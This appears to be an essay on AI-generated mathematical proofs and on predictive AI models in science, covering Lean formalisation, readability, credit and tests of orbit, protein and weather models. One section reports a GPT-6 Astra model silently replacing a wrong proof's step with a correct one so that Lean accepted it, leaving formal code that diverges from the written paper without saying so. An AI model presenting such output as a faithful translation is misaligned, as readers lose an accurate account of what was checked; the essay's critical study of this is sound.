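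Readers have no one to ask about most of these results. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake and could answer questions about the work. OpenAI's October papers name only the company as author. A spokesperson said one of them was the work of everyone at OpenAI, which leaves a reader who is stuck on a lemma with no particular person to contact. Tao remarks that the Riemann proof, by contrast, at least has a human author who can help people digest it.

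Readers can't reconstruct the search from the papers either. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Without a record of the failed attempts, it is hard to tell which steps of a proof were difficult and which were routine.

Some of the October results are better understood. The best known is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have unpacked its proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof is also atypical because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to produce it.

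### A verified theorem with an unverified explanation

A readable paper with a Lean proof seems to offer both an explanation people can follow and a proof a computer can check. In September 2026, OpenAI released a readable paper and a Lean proof of its result about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in a finite time. It described its Lean code as a formalization of the results in the paper.

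Readers might conclude that Lean had checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it had not. They begin with a school exercise, which is to prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that neither factor is negative. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. They then asked a version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into Lean code that compiles. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean has verified the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

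This can happen because of how people usually set the task. The AI system gets a correct formal statement and a written proof to use as a guide. It writes Lean code, runs the checker, and revises the code until the checker accepts it. The checker compares the code only with the statement, not with the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has an incentive to abandon it, because no faithful translation of a wrong step will pass.

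In the Navier–Stokes case, Bastounis and colleagues found at least two places where the paper and the Lean code differ. One is a lemma about reversing a kind of differentiation, which states how smooth a function must be for the result of the reversal to have a given smoothness. In the paper, the function needs four more derivatives than the result, but the theorems in the Lean code all require five.

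The difference comes from the way each proof controls an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like the cube of the frequency, and with five they shrink like the fourth power:

paper: Σ 1/(1 + |k|)³  Lean: Σ 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴

Both sums are finite because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. So the paper's stronger claim looks reasonable on this point, but it is not the claim that Lean checked.

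The other discrepancy is larger. At one step in proving that two solutions must be the same, the paper uses a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform to bound an integral involving the pressure. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses an easier fact about the same operation, but its bound has an extra term.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. It is also not unusual for a formal proof to depart from the original. Hales reorganised much of his own argument when he formalised it, but he knew what he had changed, whereas readers of OpenAI's paper had no easy way to find out how the formal proof differed from the original.

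The mismatch matters most to people who want to use the work elsewhere. If a mathematician applies the paper's lemma to a function with only four derivatives, the Lean certificate does not cover her case, because the checked version requires five. Much of a proof's methodological value lies in the lemmas and techniques that readers take from the paper, and these still need ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

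They argue that translating the Lean proof back into English and publishing that instead would not solve the problem, because someone would have to check the translation too. They also argue that a faithful translation requires removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose, which is in general harder than the halting problem, a task no computer program can perform in every case. This result is about all possible texts, and it does not rule out comparing one paper with one body of code. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it located the discrepancy in under three and a half minutes, although confirming such findings by hand was slow.

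As Torres observes, the Riemann proof avoided this problem because there was no written version for it to contradict. But the problem will arise again for anyone who writes one, because the certificate will not cover a readable account of the proof. People will have to check that account separately.

### How well the machines explain themselves

First Proof provides some evidence about the quality of AI-written proofs that people are meant to read. The mathematicians who run it choose problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so that no model can have seen the answers. In February 2026, they gave anyone interested a week to solve the first ten problems, according to *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026).

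OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems. Its staff at first thought that its attempt at the second was probably correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI (2026) concluded that this attempt was wrong and that at least five others had a high chance of being right. So the people who ran the model could not reliably tell from its text whether it had succeeded.

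Litt complained that the main ideas in these solutions were often unclear and that the models seldom introduced new objects or terms. These complaints apply even to the correct solutions. A new definition shows readers what to pay attention to and gives them something to reuse. The algebraic proof about sums of two squares is correct but has the same weakness. It never mentions the norm, the idea someone would need to handle a² + 2b².

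The referees also graded exposition, so the passing grades on seven of the ten problems in the second batch are evidence against the view that AI proofs are bound to be unreadable. But that figure takes the best of four systems, so someone using only one would probably do worse. The test may also make the proofs seem more readable than they would be in ordinary use, because the people who set the problems already knew a solution. An expert who knows the main idea can recognise it even in a proof that obscures it, but a newcomer may miss it, and everyone would be a newcomer to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

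### Whether an unreadable derivation is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede respond to proofs of this kind by questioning whether they deserve the name. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can go through it alone and see that it is right.
2. To give people such reasons, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
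3. A program can check a formal proof that no one grasps, so passing the check does not make a proof intelligible.
4. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not give people any grasp of why it is true.
5. It is therefore not a proof in the sense that has mattered to mathematicians.

De Toffoli and Duede know that many mathematicians would rank formal proofs above readable ones. As they describe it, the usual explanation of why readable proofs work is that someone could in principle convert each of them into a formal proof. On this view, formal proof is the ideal and the readable version a convenient approximation. De Toffoli and Duede reply that the wave of AI-generated formalizations might lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from proofs, and that formal proofs do not rule out every error either.

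On the opposing view, a proof is a chain of valid steps from axioms to a theorem. Whether anyone can follow the chain depends on the reader and doesn't affect whether it is a proof. Teller defended the computer proof of the four-colour theorem this way, and the Lean and Mathlib communities simply call Alpöge's work a proof.

This view is more convincing about justification. The weak point in De Toffoli and Duede's case is the step from the first premise to the second. People can avoid taking a theorem on trust by following the argument, but they can also do so by running a checker. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check on the Riemann proof without relying on Alpöge, Anthropic or any referee. They have to trust the checker, just as a person who works through hundreds of pages by hand has to trust her own memory and attention. De Toffoli and Duede also grant that mathematicians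 rely on one another outside their own specialities and that readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

They could correctly answer that someone who runs a checker learns only that valid reasons exist, not what they are. That is a real loss of understanding, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

The definition also has the awkward consequence that if number theorists come to understand Sernau's 76,000 lines of code over the next few years, the code will become a proof without having changed. De Toffoli and Duede might accept this, since they describe trust in proofs as something a community builds over time. It would still be hard to say when the code became a proof, because understanding comes in degrees.

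A second manuscript shows why readability isn't enough. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had already spent months on the draft, but before the day was over Vakil announced that readers had used AI to find problems in it. Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready. Mathematicians could read it but not yet trust it, and De Toffoli and Duede do not suggest that it settles whether the hypothesis is true. Only Alpöge's code does that, although mathematicians could not yet read it.

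### What is missing, whatever the name

Both sides of this dispute could agree on every fact about the Riemann proof, including that the theorem is true, that the code establishes it, and that nobody could explain the argument to other experts when Alpöge released it. Adopting or rejecting De Toffoli and Duede's definition would not change how certain mathematicians are of the hypothesis or how well they understand it. The definition could still affect who gets credit, because a field that gives its prizes for proofs will reward unexplained ones if they count as proofs. But the field could also reward explanations separately, without changing what counts as a proof.

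The missing understanding is roughly what Ben had and Ada lacked. A number theorist who understood the proof could explain, without running any code, why the chain of theta lifts has to be about √X long and what goes wrong if it is much shorter. She could also judge whether the method extends to the broader family of functions in the extended Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge expects that it does, but thinks he will need more time to prove it. The lack of understanding matters least for detecting errors, because the checkers now do most of that.

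The use of AI alone does not explain the gap. Tao ranked three results from the same day by how far people had digested them. Alpöge had worked on all three, using AI heavily each time, and each had a Lean proof. He and two colleagues had written a readable paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Another paper, on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem without outside forces, was rough but had a clear strategy of computing an approximate solution and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Its ideas may be harder, but it was also the only one of the three that no one had yet written up.

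Many people want someone to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it, although they had known for ten days that the theorem was true. Most of the problems in OpenAI's October release are unlikely to attract such a crowd, and only a handful of specialists may be able to explain each solution to anyone else.

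## Accurate prediction without explanation in the empirical sciences

Once a program has checked a proof, the theorem is true in every case it covers. Scientists have no such check for a model that predicts a storm's path or a protein's shape. They usually train the model on part of their data and test its predictions on the rest. A high score gives them good reason to trust the model on similar cases, but much less reason to think it works the way nature does.

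### Two explanations that fit the same data

Suppose a naval surgeon in 1800 had records of thousands of sailors with scurvy who had drunk different amounts of lemon juice. The juice contains both acid and vitamin C. Let A be the amount of acid a sailor received and C the amount of vitamin C, each measured in lemons' worth. A then equals C in every record, so every formula of the form

recovery = wA + (1 − w)C

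makes the same predictions. If w is 1, acid does all the work, and if w is 0, the vitamin does. The surgeon could hold back a fifth of the records as a test, but A equals C in those too, so both formulas would get the same score. He could tell them apart only with a drink in which the two amounts differ, such as the vinegar in Lind's trial or the lime juice that the navy bought later.

Held-back data still expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. But they come from the same source as those examples, so they contain the same coincidences. A modern model also has millions of adjustable numbers instead of one, so two models have far more ways to give the same answers on all the available data and different answers elsewhere. Researchers have to change the problem, as the teacher did with Ada and Ben, to find out what a model relies on.

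### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately, but it did not explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to situations nobody has observed. If the sun were twice as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance would complete an orbit in about 258 days. Kepler could have discovered that only by watching such a planet. Toulmin saw a similar gap between Babylonian forecasts and Greek explanations, though Newton's explanation also predicted well, unlike the Greek ones.

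Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI model trained only on planetary positions, the kind of data Kepler had, would arrive at something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on 20 billion tokens (units of input) of this data to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

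In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and what happens next depends only on that state. Vafa and colleagues designed a probe to test whether the model generalises according to the state. They created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers depended only on the state. They retrained a copy of the model on each task and looked at its answers for other orbits. A model that had organised orbits as Newton did would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This model gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

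The researchers also retrained the model to predict the gravitational force itself, using 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for a simple formula that would reproduce the model's predicted forces. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which does not mention distance at all, and neither do two of the others. When they gave a simple predictor the true state of each system and repeated the search, it found Newton's law all five times. The law was therefore there to be found.

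Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used different rules of thumb in different situations. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models nearly always proposed legal ones. When they retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the original training had rewarded only predicting the next move.

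### Whether the probe damaged the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the retraining destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without retraining the model, and fitted a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the true force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the force. When they retrained the model as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation fell to 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the model had already done much of the conversion from positions to forces. The formula search on the readout found a 1/r² term, along with a messy remainder.

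According to Internò and colleagues, the stars in the retraining data all had the same mass, so the model could do well on that data while losing information about speed and distance. It is unclear how much this explains the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the stars in their larger set of solar systems had between half and five times the sun's mass.

Retraining can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tried both methods on simulated supernovae, which their models predicted badly. With the readouts, they found almost nothing, but full retraining produced a correlation of 0.71. A test that involves retraining evidently measures partly what the model learns during the test. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) similarly warns that when a model generates a wrong video, this does not necessarily mean it lacks the physical law.

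Both teams could be right about the orbits, because the model may contain information about the force without using it when it learns something new. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a readout can recover a quantity but cannot show whether the model uses it. A scientist hoping to discover a new law would also not know which quantity to look for. Internò and colleagues knew to look for force, but Kepler would not have known to do so.

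### When the better forecaster has the poorer theory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the original failure to how positions were represented in the model's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a model without reliable distances can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not compound.

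They then varied how many past positions a model could see. With 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it was the other way round. Newton's mechanics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The two positions supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Training therefore favors computing something equivalent to the force when a model is given only two positions, whereas a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

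The models that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because they fitted each curve to a hundred positions, so an error in any one position mattered less. A team that chose between these models by their prediction scores would pick the Keplerian models over the Newtonian ones. However, the experiment was simpler than the original. Every orbit had the same central mass, so no model could have learned how the force depends on mass.

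Formulas that people can read can also predict accurately without being scientifically valid. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 118 problems from current research and asked for a formula to fit each set of data. They scored the formulas on how well they predicted held-back data and, separately, on whether they met scientific requirements taken from the literature. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above chance. This rose to 66.4% when the difference in accuracy was large.

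Predictive accuracy is therefore a weak proxy for sound explanation when scientists choose between candidates for the same problem. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports another sign of this in models that predict missing entries in tables. These models interpolate physical data well but show no sign of using the fact that the units in a physical law must balance.

AI systems can get further when allowed to run experiments. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in an artificial world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance rather than its square. It stated the correct law and explained it in words. Unlike the orbit model, it had read a great deal of physics, but it could also choose its own measurements and so distinguish between explanations that would fit a fixed dataset equally well.

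### AlphaFold and the altered binding sites

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence far more accurately than earlier programs did. It relies partly on comparisons with related proteins. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A protein folds because of forces among its atoms and between those atoms and the surrounding water. The sequences of related proteins play no part in this process, so comparing them gives good evidence of the shape but doesn't explain how the protein folds.

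AlphaFold outputs a protein's finished shape. This does not show the order in which the parts of the chain come together, how long they take or why some chains misfold. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites earlier research that found AlphaFold was not learning the physics of folding.

Masters and colleagues tested newer models that predict a protein's structure together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug that binds to it. One of these, AlphaFold 3, places the ligand within 0.2 nanometres of its true position in about 81% of cases on a standard test, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. The researchers wanted to know whether such models achieve this accuracy by capturing the forces that hold a ligand in place.

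The researchers started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids are in close contact with the ATP. They changed all eleven in three ways and gave the altered sequences to four models.

- They replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed almost everything that had held the ATP. All four models still placed it in the same position.
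- They replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket. Some models shifted the ATP, but two left it entirely inside, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity. The models still put the ATP in the original pocket.

The team then made the same changes to a standard set of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. With each change, more than half of the ligands that the model had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Its confidence score was little help in identifying the failures.

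Masters and colleagues think the models' inputs explain much of this. The models use related proteins and known structures found by a search, and changing eleven of a protein's amino acids is likely to leave the search results the same. A model then receives nearly the same information and gives nearly the same answer.

An ordinary test on held-out structures would not have revealed the problem. None of the models had been trained on MEK1, another protein in the study, yet three of the four placed its ligand correctly. Those three still placed it there after the researchers had disrupted the binding site. Databases of these structures consist of complexes in which the ligand binds, so a model that recognises familiar pockets can score as well on them as one that calculates the forces involved.

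The three changes are not equally strong evidence, however. Masters and colleagues also simulated the movements of the atoms and found that ATP stayed bound to the normal enzyme 61% of the time, compared with 42% after the change to glycine and zero after each of the other two. The models were therefore not clearly wrong about glycine. All these comparisons are with simulations, not laboratory measurements.

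The models' predictions did respond to some chemical changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with more and more positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and another model eventually placed part of the molecule outside the pocket. They also added methyl groups one by one to a sugar, which weakened its hold on a different protein. One model, Chai-1, placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first addition. They count this as the expected response, although in their own simulation the sugar with one added methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

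An enzyme with eleven such changes would not occur in nature, but smaller changes of this kind matter in medicine. Tumours and viruses often become resistant to a drug when mutations change the site where the drug binds. A researcher who used one of these models to check whether a drug binds a mutant protein could get a structure with the drug firmly in place, because the prediction was based on the familiar protein and did not account for the mutation.

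### Storms stronger than any in the records

Conventional weather forecasts solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models fit patterns in decades of past weather, and they are now more accurate on average and need much less computing power to run. But the storms people most need to know about are rare, and a changing climate may bring some stronger than any on record.

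In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, another without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest, and others without such storms from a single ocean basin. They tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

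Sun and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that the version of the weather model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, yet it forecast global weather about as well as the other versions. Strong cyclones cover so little of the globe at any time that a model can fail on them and still get an excellent average score.

The versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean did better. They could use what they had learned from Atlantic cyclones to forecast Pacific ones, which Hassanzadeh had not expected (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The team reached the same conclusion from Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. A model that had only memorised what tends to happen in each place could not have applied what it learned in one region to another, so it must have learned something more general about storms. But this did not enable it to forecast strong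 storms from weak ones.

One possible remedy is to add artificial storms to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show how to make them. They slightly altered the recorded conditions before Hurricane Fiona in 2022, and their weather model produced a storm with a track like Sandy's, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. The artificial storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm.

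More recent models do better on cyclones in some respects. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, the learned model FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the physics-based forecasts did.

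FGN also reproduced the physical relationship between wind and pressure in tropical cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. Its training did not directly reward this, because it scored each variable at each location separately. The rank correlation between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not mean the model had learned the mechanism behind the relationship.

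FGN and another learned model, GenCast, still underestimated the strongest winds. The cause may be ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that both models mainly trained on, because it also underestimates cyclone winds. If so, a test on held-back years of ERA5 could not reveal the whole error, since it would compare the forecasts with winds that are themselves too low.

These results do not overturn those of Sun and colleagues. The newer models' training data still included strong cyclones, and a model can reproduce the link between wind and pressure by copying patterns from storms in that data. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2026 that physics-based forecasts were still better for record-breaking extremes.

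### Whether opacity is the obstacle

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to gaining understanding from a predictive model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She considers this a greater obstacle than opacity, the inability to follow the millions of calculations behind a prediction. For example, doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. A program that classifies photographs of moles can therefore add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations.

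The protein tests support her. Masters and colleagues changed the inputs and watched the outputs, without deciphering any model, and learned that the link between the predictions and the chemistry of binding was weaker than the benchmark scores suggested. The weather tests support her too, but show that the link can be strong for one use of a model and weak for another. Forecasters compare predictions with the weather every day, which gives them plenty of evidence about ordinary conditions but almost none about record-breaking storms.

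The orbit experiment is a harder case for Sullivan. Vafa and colleagues generated the data from Newton's laws, so the law governing the planets was already known, and the model's predictions were almost perfect. Researchers still disagree about whether the model contains the law of gravitation, because they cannot read it directly and have to rely on probes that may mislead them. Here the model's opacity makes the evidence hard to get. Sullivan could reply that astronomers can ignore this dispute because it is about the model, but an astronomer who hoped to learn an unknown law from such a model could not ignore it.

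Duede, who with De Toffoli questioned whether the Riemann proof is a proof, is more permissive about opacity in discovery. He argues that scientists can safely take suggestions from an opaque model if they justify the results in some other way. How the model arrived at those results then matters as little as whether a chemist got an idea from a dream.

In drug discovery, researchers often use a predicted protein structure to choose promising molecules, then measure in the laboratory whether those molecules bind. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites studies in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new ligands as experimental structures did, and of similar quality. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions search programs that proposed physics experiments which people at first dismissed as impossible and later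 validated.

But laboratory tests catch only the molecules that a model wrongly recommends, because nobody tests the good ones it wrongly rejects. Justifying an answer can also become harder than finding one. Huang and colleagues found that the weaker language models came up with formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones, because they could not tell which of their candidates was best.

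Duede's condition is hardest to meet when people have to act before they can check a prediction. Nobody can confirm a hurricane forecast until the hurricane arrives, and by then it is too late to evacuate. Forecasters can compare a learned model's forecast with a physics-based one, which at least has different weaknesses. If the two disagree about a storm stronger than any in the training data, the learned model's excellent average record is not a good reason to prefer its forecast.

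### When a prediction is enough

A prediction alone is often enough when people only need to know what will happen and the model has done well on similar cases. It also helps if mistakes do little harm or quickly become obvious. A shipping company routing a freighter around an ordinary cyclone does not need to know why a learned model expects the storm to turn north, nor does a chemist choosing a hundred molecules to test need to know why a model ranked them as it did.

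Someone who wants to change an outcome needs more than an accurate prediction of it. Before the heart-drug trial, doctors could not have learned that suppressing extra beats might kill patients even from a model that predicted deaths perfectly from recordings of heartbeats, because the model would have been trained on patients whose extra beats nobody had tried to suppress.

It can also be hard to tell whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones. For FourCastNet, a cyclone in an unfamiliar ocean was similar enough, but one of unfamiliar strength was not. A protein with eleven altered amino acids has almost the same sequence as the original, but the pocket where ATP binds is completely different. Someone who knows how ATP binds can see immediately that those eleven amino acids matter more than the rest, and that the model's record on the normal enzyme is no longer a reason to trust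 its prediction for the altered one.

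## How ready answers change what a field works on

Bessis had already left academic research when he gave his last invited talk, in Lausanne. That morning he had seen how to prove a new theorem, and he added it to his final slide as an informal remark. He was too busy with his company to write up the proof, so he hoped that some young mathematician would. Bessis now thinks this hope was naive, because by claiming the theorem he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

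AI played no part in this, but it could have the same effect on whole fields. Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first, and little to anyone who later explains it. Bessis quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". This did less damage while people found the proofs, because the credit for a theorem also rewarded the work of understanding it. Someone who had spent three years on a proof already understood it and could explain it in a few weeks. Someone who starts from a machine's proof may need a year to understand it, and will then get credit only for exposition. If she cares about her career, she will probably spend that year on an open problem instead.

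A field could also run short of ideas. Bessis thinks the literature holds a huge stock of unnoticed connections between one mathematician's problem and another's concept. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred articles out of millions, so AI systems are much better placed to find these connections. But a tool that only collects the solutions adds much less to the stock than a person who makes such a connection, who usually adds new concepts and questions.

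If this mechanism is strong, researchers are likely to leave a topic once a tool has produced the answer to its main question, even though nobody can yet explain that answer. Curiosity or teaching could still be enough to keep them working on it.

### Navier–Stokes as a source of methods

On 3 September 2026 Tao posted a six-part thread on how AI could damage a field by solving its main problem. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open. He argued that the answer would have little practical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods, and a theorem about whether flows stay smooth would not change how they work.

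Tao wrote that, until recently, the problem had been on course to become a success story in which AI would help solve it and prepare the next round of progress. A few days later, Tao (2026) described the mainstream approach. Researchers use simulations or machine learning to find a candidate for a flow that blows up, and then have to prove that the candidate is stable. Other mathematicians can study both the candidate and the proof.

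eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises the fifth post, in which Tao feared that a company would run the whole search internally, with enormous computing power, and keep the process private. The company would technically have solved the problem but added almost nothing to mathematics. Tao wrote that such a solution "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

By its own account, which the software developer Willison quotes, OpenAI had started such a search two days earlier, on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI had a verified proof by 6 September. Its agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output on this problem alone. This resembles Tao's scenario, except that OpenAI also released a readable paper.

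The race disrupted some explanatory work. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI to prove that solutions to several fluid equations can blow up, and had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form. Tao (2026) reports that outside events made them publish far earlier than they planned.

His larger claim, about what happens to the field afterwards, would gain support if specialists moved to other subjects, or if they kept extending OpenAI's theorem without learning anything they could use on other equations. So far, the evidence is mostly against it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's September result extended a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which builds up a flow in stages, each time adding a small, localised wave that varies rapidly in space. The slower parts of the flow amplify this wave exponentially until it takes over, just in time for the next stage, while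 the wave barely affects them. Buckmaster was able to explain the key ideas to Tao over the phone.

In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster needed a smooth outside force to make solutions of the Euler equations blow up. By 20 November, as Tao noted, they and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof that needs no such force. People were still proving new theorems and writing readable papers on the subject ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on these equations before OpenAI started, and ten weeks is too short to tell whether students will take up the subject.

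A better test may come from a paper that Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar released in the same week as OpenAI's proof. They used a neural network to find a candidate for a blowup of the Euler equations without outside force. The candidate looks stable in numerical tests, but Tao thought proving this might still take enormous effort. Anyone who proves it now will not be the first to show that such flows blow up. If mathematicians complete the proof anyway, because they want to understand stable blowups, that will be good evidence against displacement. If they give up, the reason may be the lost credit or the difficulty of the proof.

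Hadamard matrices are a purer case of an answer without a method. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four. In August 2026 Alpöge published some new ones by posting a long string of plus and minus signs on the social network X. Anyone can check such a grid by comparing its rows, but the grid does not show how to construct the next one. Anthropic refused to publish the logs or the derivation, according to 凤凰网's *千禧年数学难题被AI一周攻克，陶哲轩却说整个学科正面临危机* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *The New Yorker*. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney felt as if someone had sprayed weedkiller over a whole garden of mathematics. Other mathematicians can still search the new grids for a pattern, but they will get no credit for finding the first matrices of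 those sizes.

Many leading mathematicians share this alarm. On 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had agreed on after a week of discussion. The declaration is evidence of what they fear, but not of whether their students will choose different problems.

### The sphere-packing dispute

Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing in eight dimensions, so a formal proof was not needed to confirm it. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls such a formalisation close to worthless on its own. The people who started one in 2024 did so to understand her proof better and to write library code that later projects could use.

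Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began the project with Viazovska. They and their colleagues wrote a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and divided it into small tasks. In mid-2025 they invited the public to help. They also welcomed code written by AI, which they revised to meet their standards.

One contributor, the start-up Math, Inc., was developing an AI system called Gauss. The company shared some results in the autumn and then went silent. A few months later, Hariharan learned that Gauss had finished formalising the eight-dimensional proof. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that this final stretch took five days. The company then formalised the 24-dimensional theorem. Bessis puts the code for the two theorems at about 200,000 lines. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’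 work* gives about 120,000 for the 24-dimensional proof alone.

The team worried first about credit, since most of them were early in their careers and had spent almost two years on the project. They worried more that the company would declare the project finished. AI-written proofs tend to be long and to contain only what the task requires, whereas a library needs general definitions that other proofs can build on. If everyone thought the work was done, nobody would have an incentive to revise the code. Bessis agrees that Math, Inc. had already received the recognition for the first formalisation, and that none was left for anyone who cleaned up the code afterwards.

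Patrick Massot, an expert in formalised mathematics, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and that mathematicians would never gain the better understanding they had hoped formalisation would bring. He advised young people to work on less shiny projects, which companies would be less likely to destroy. If young people follow his advice, companies will have changed what the field works on, even where the companies have not yet solved anything.

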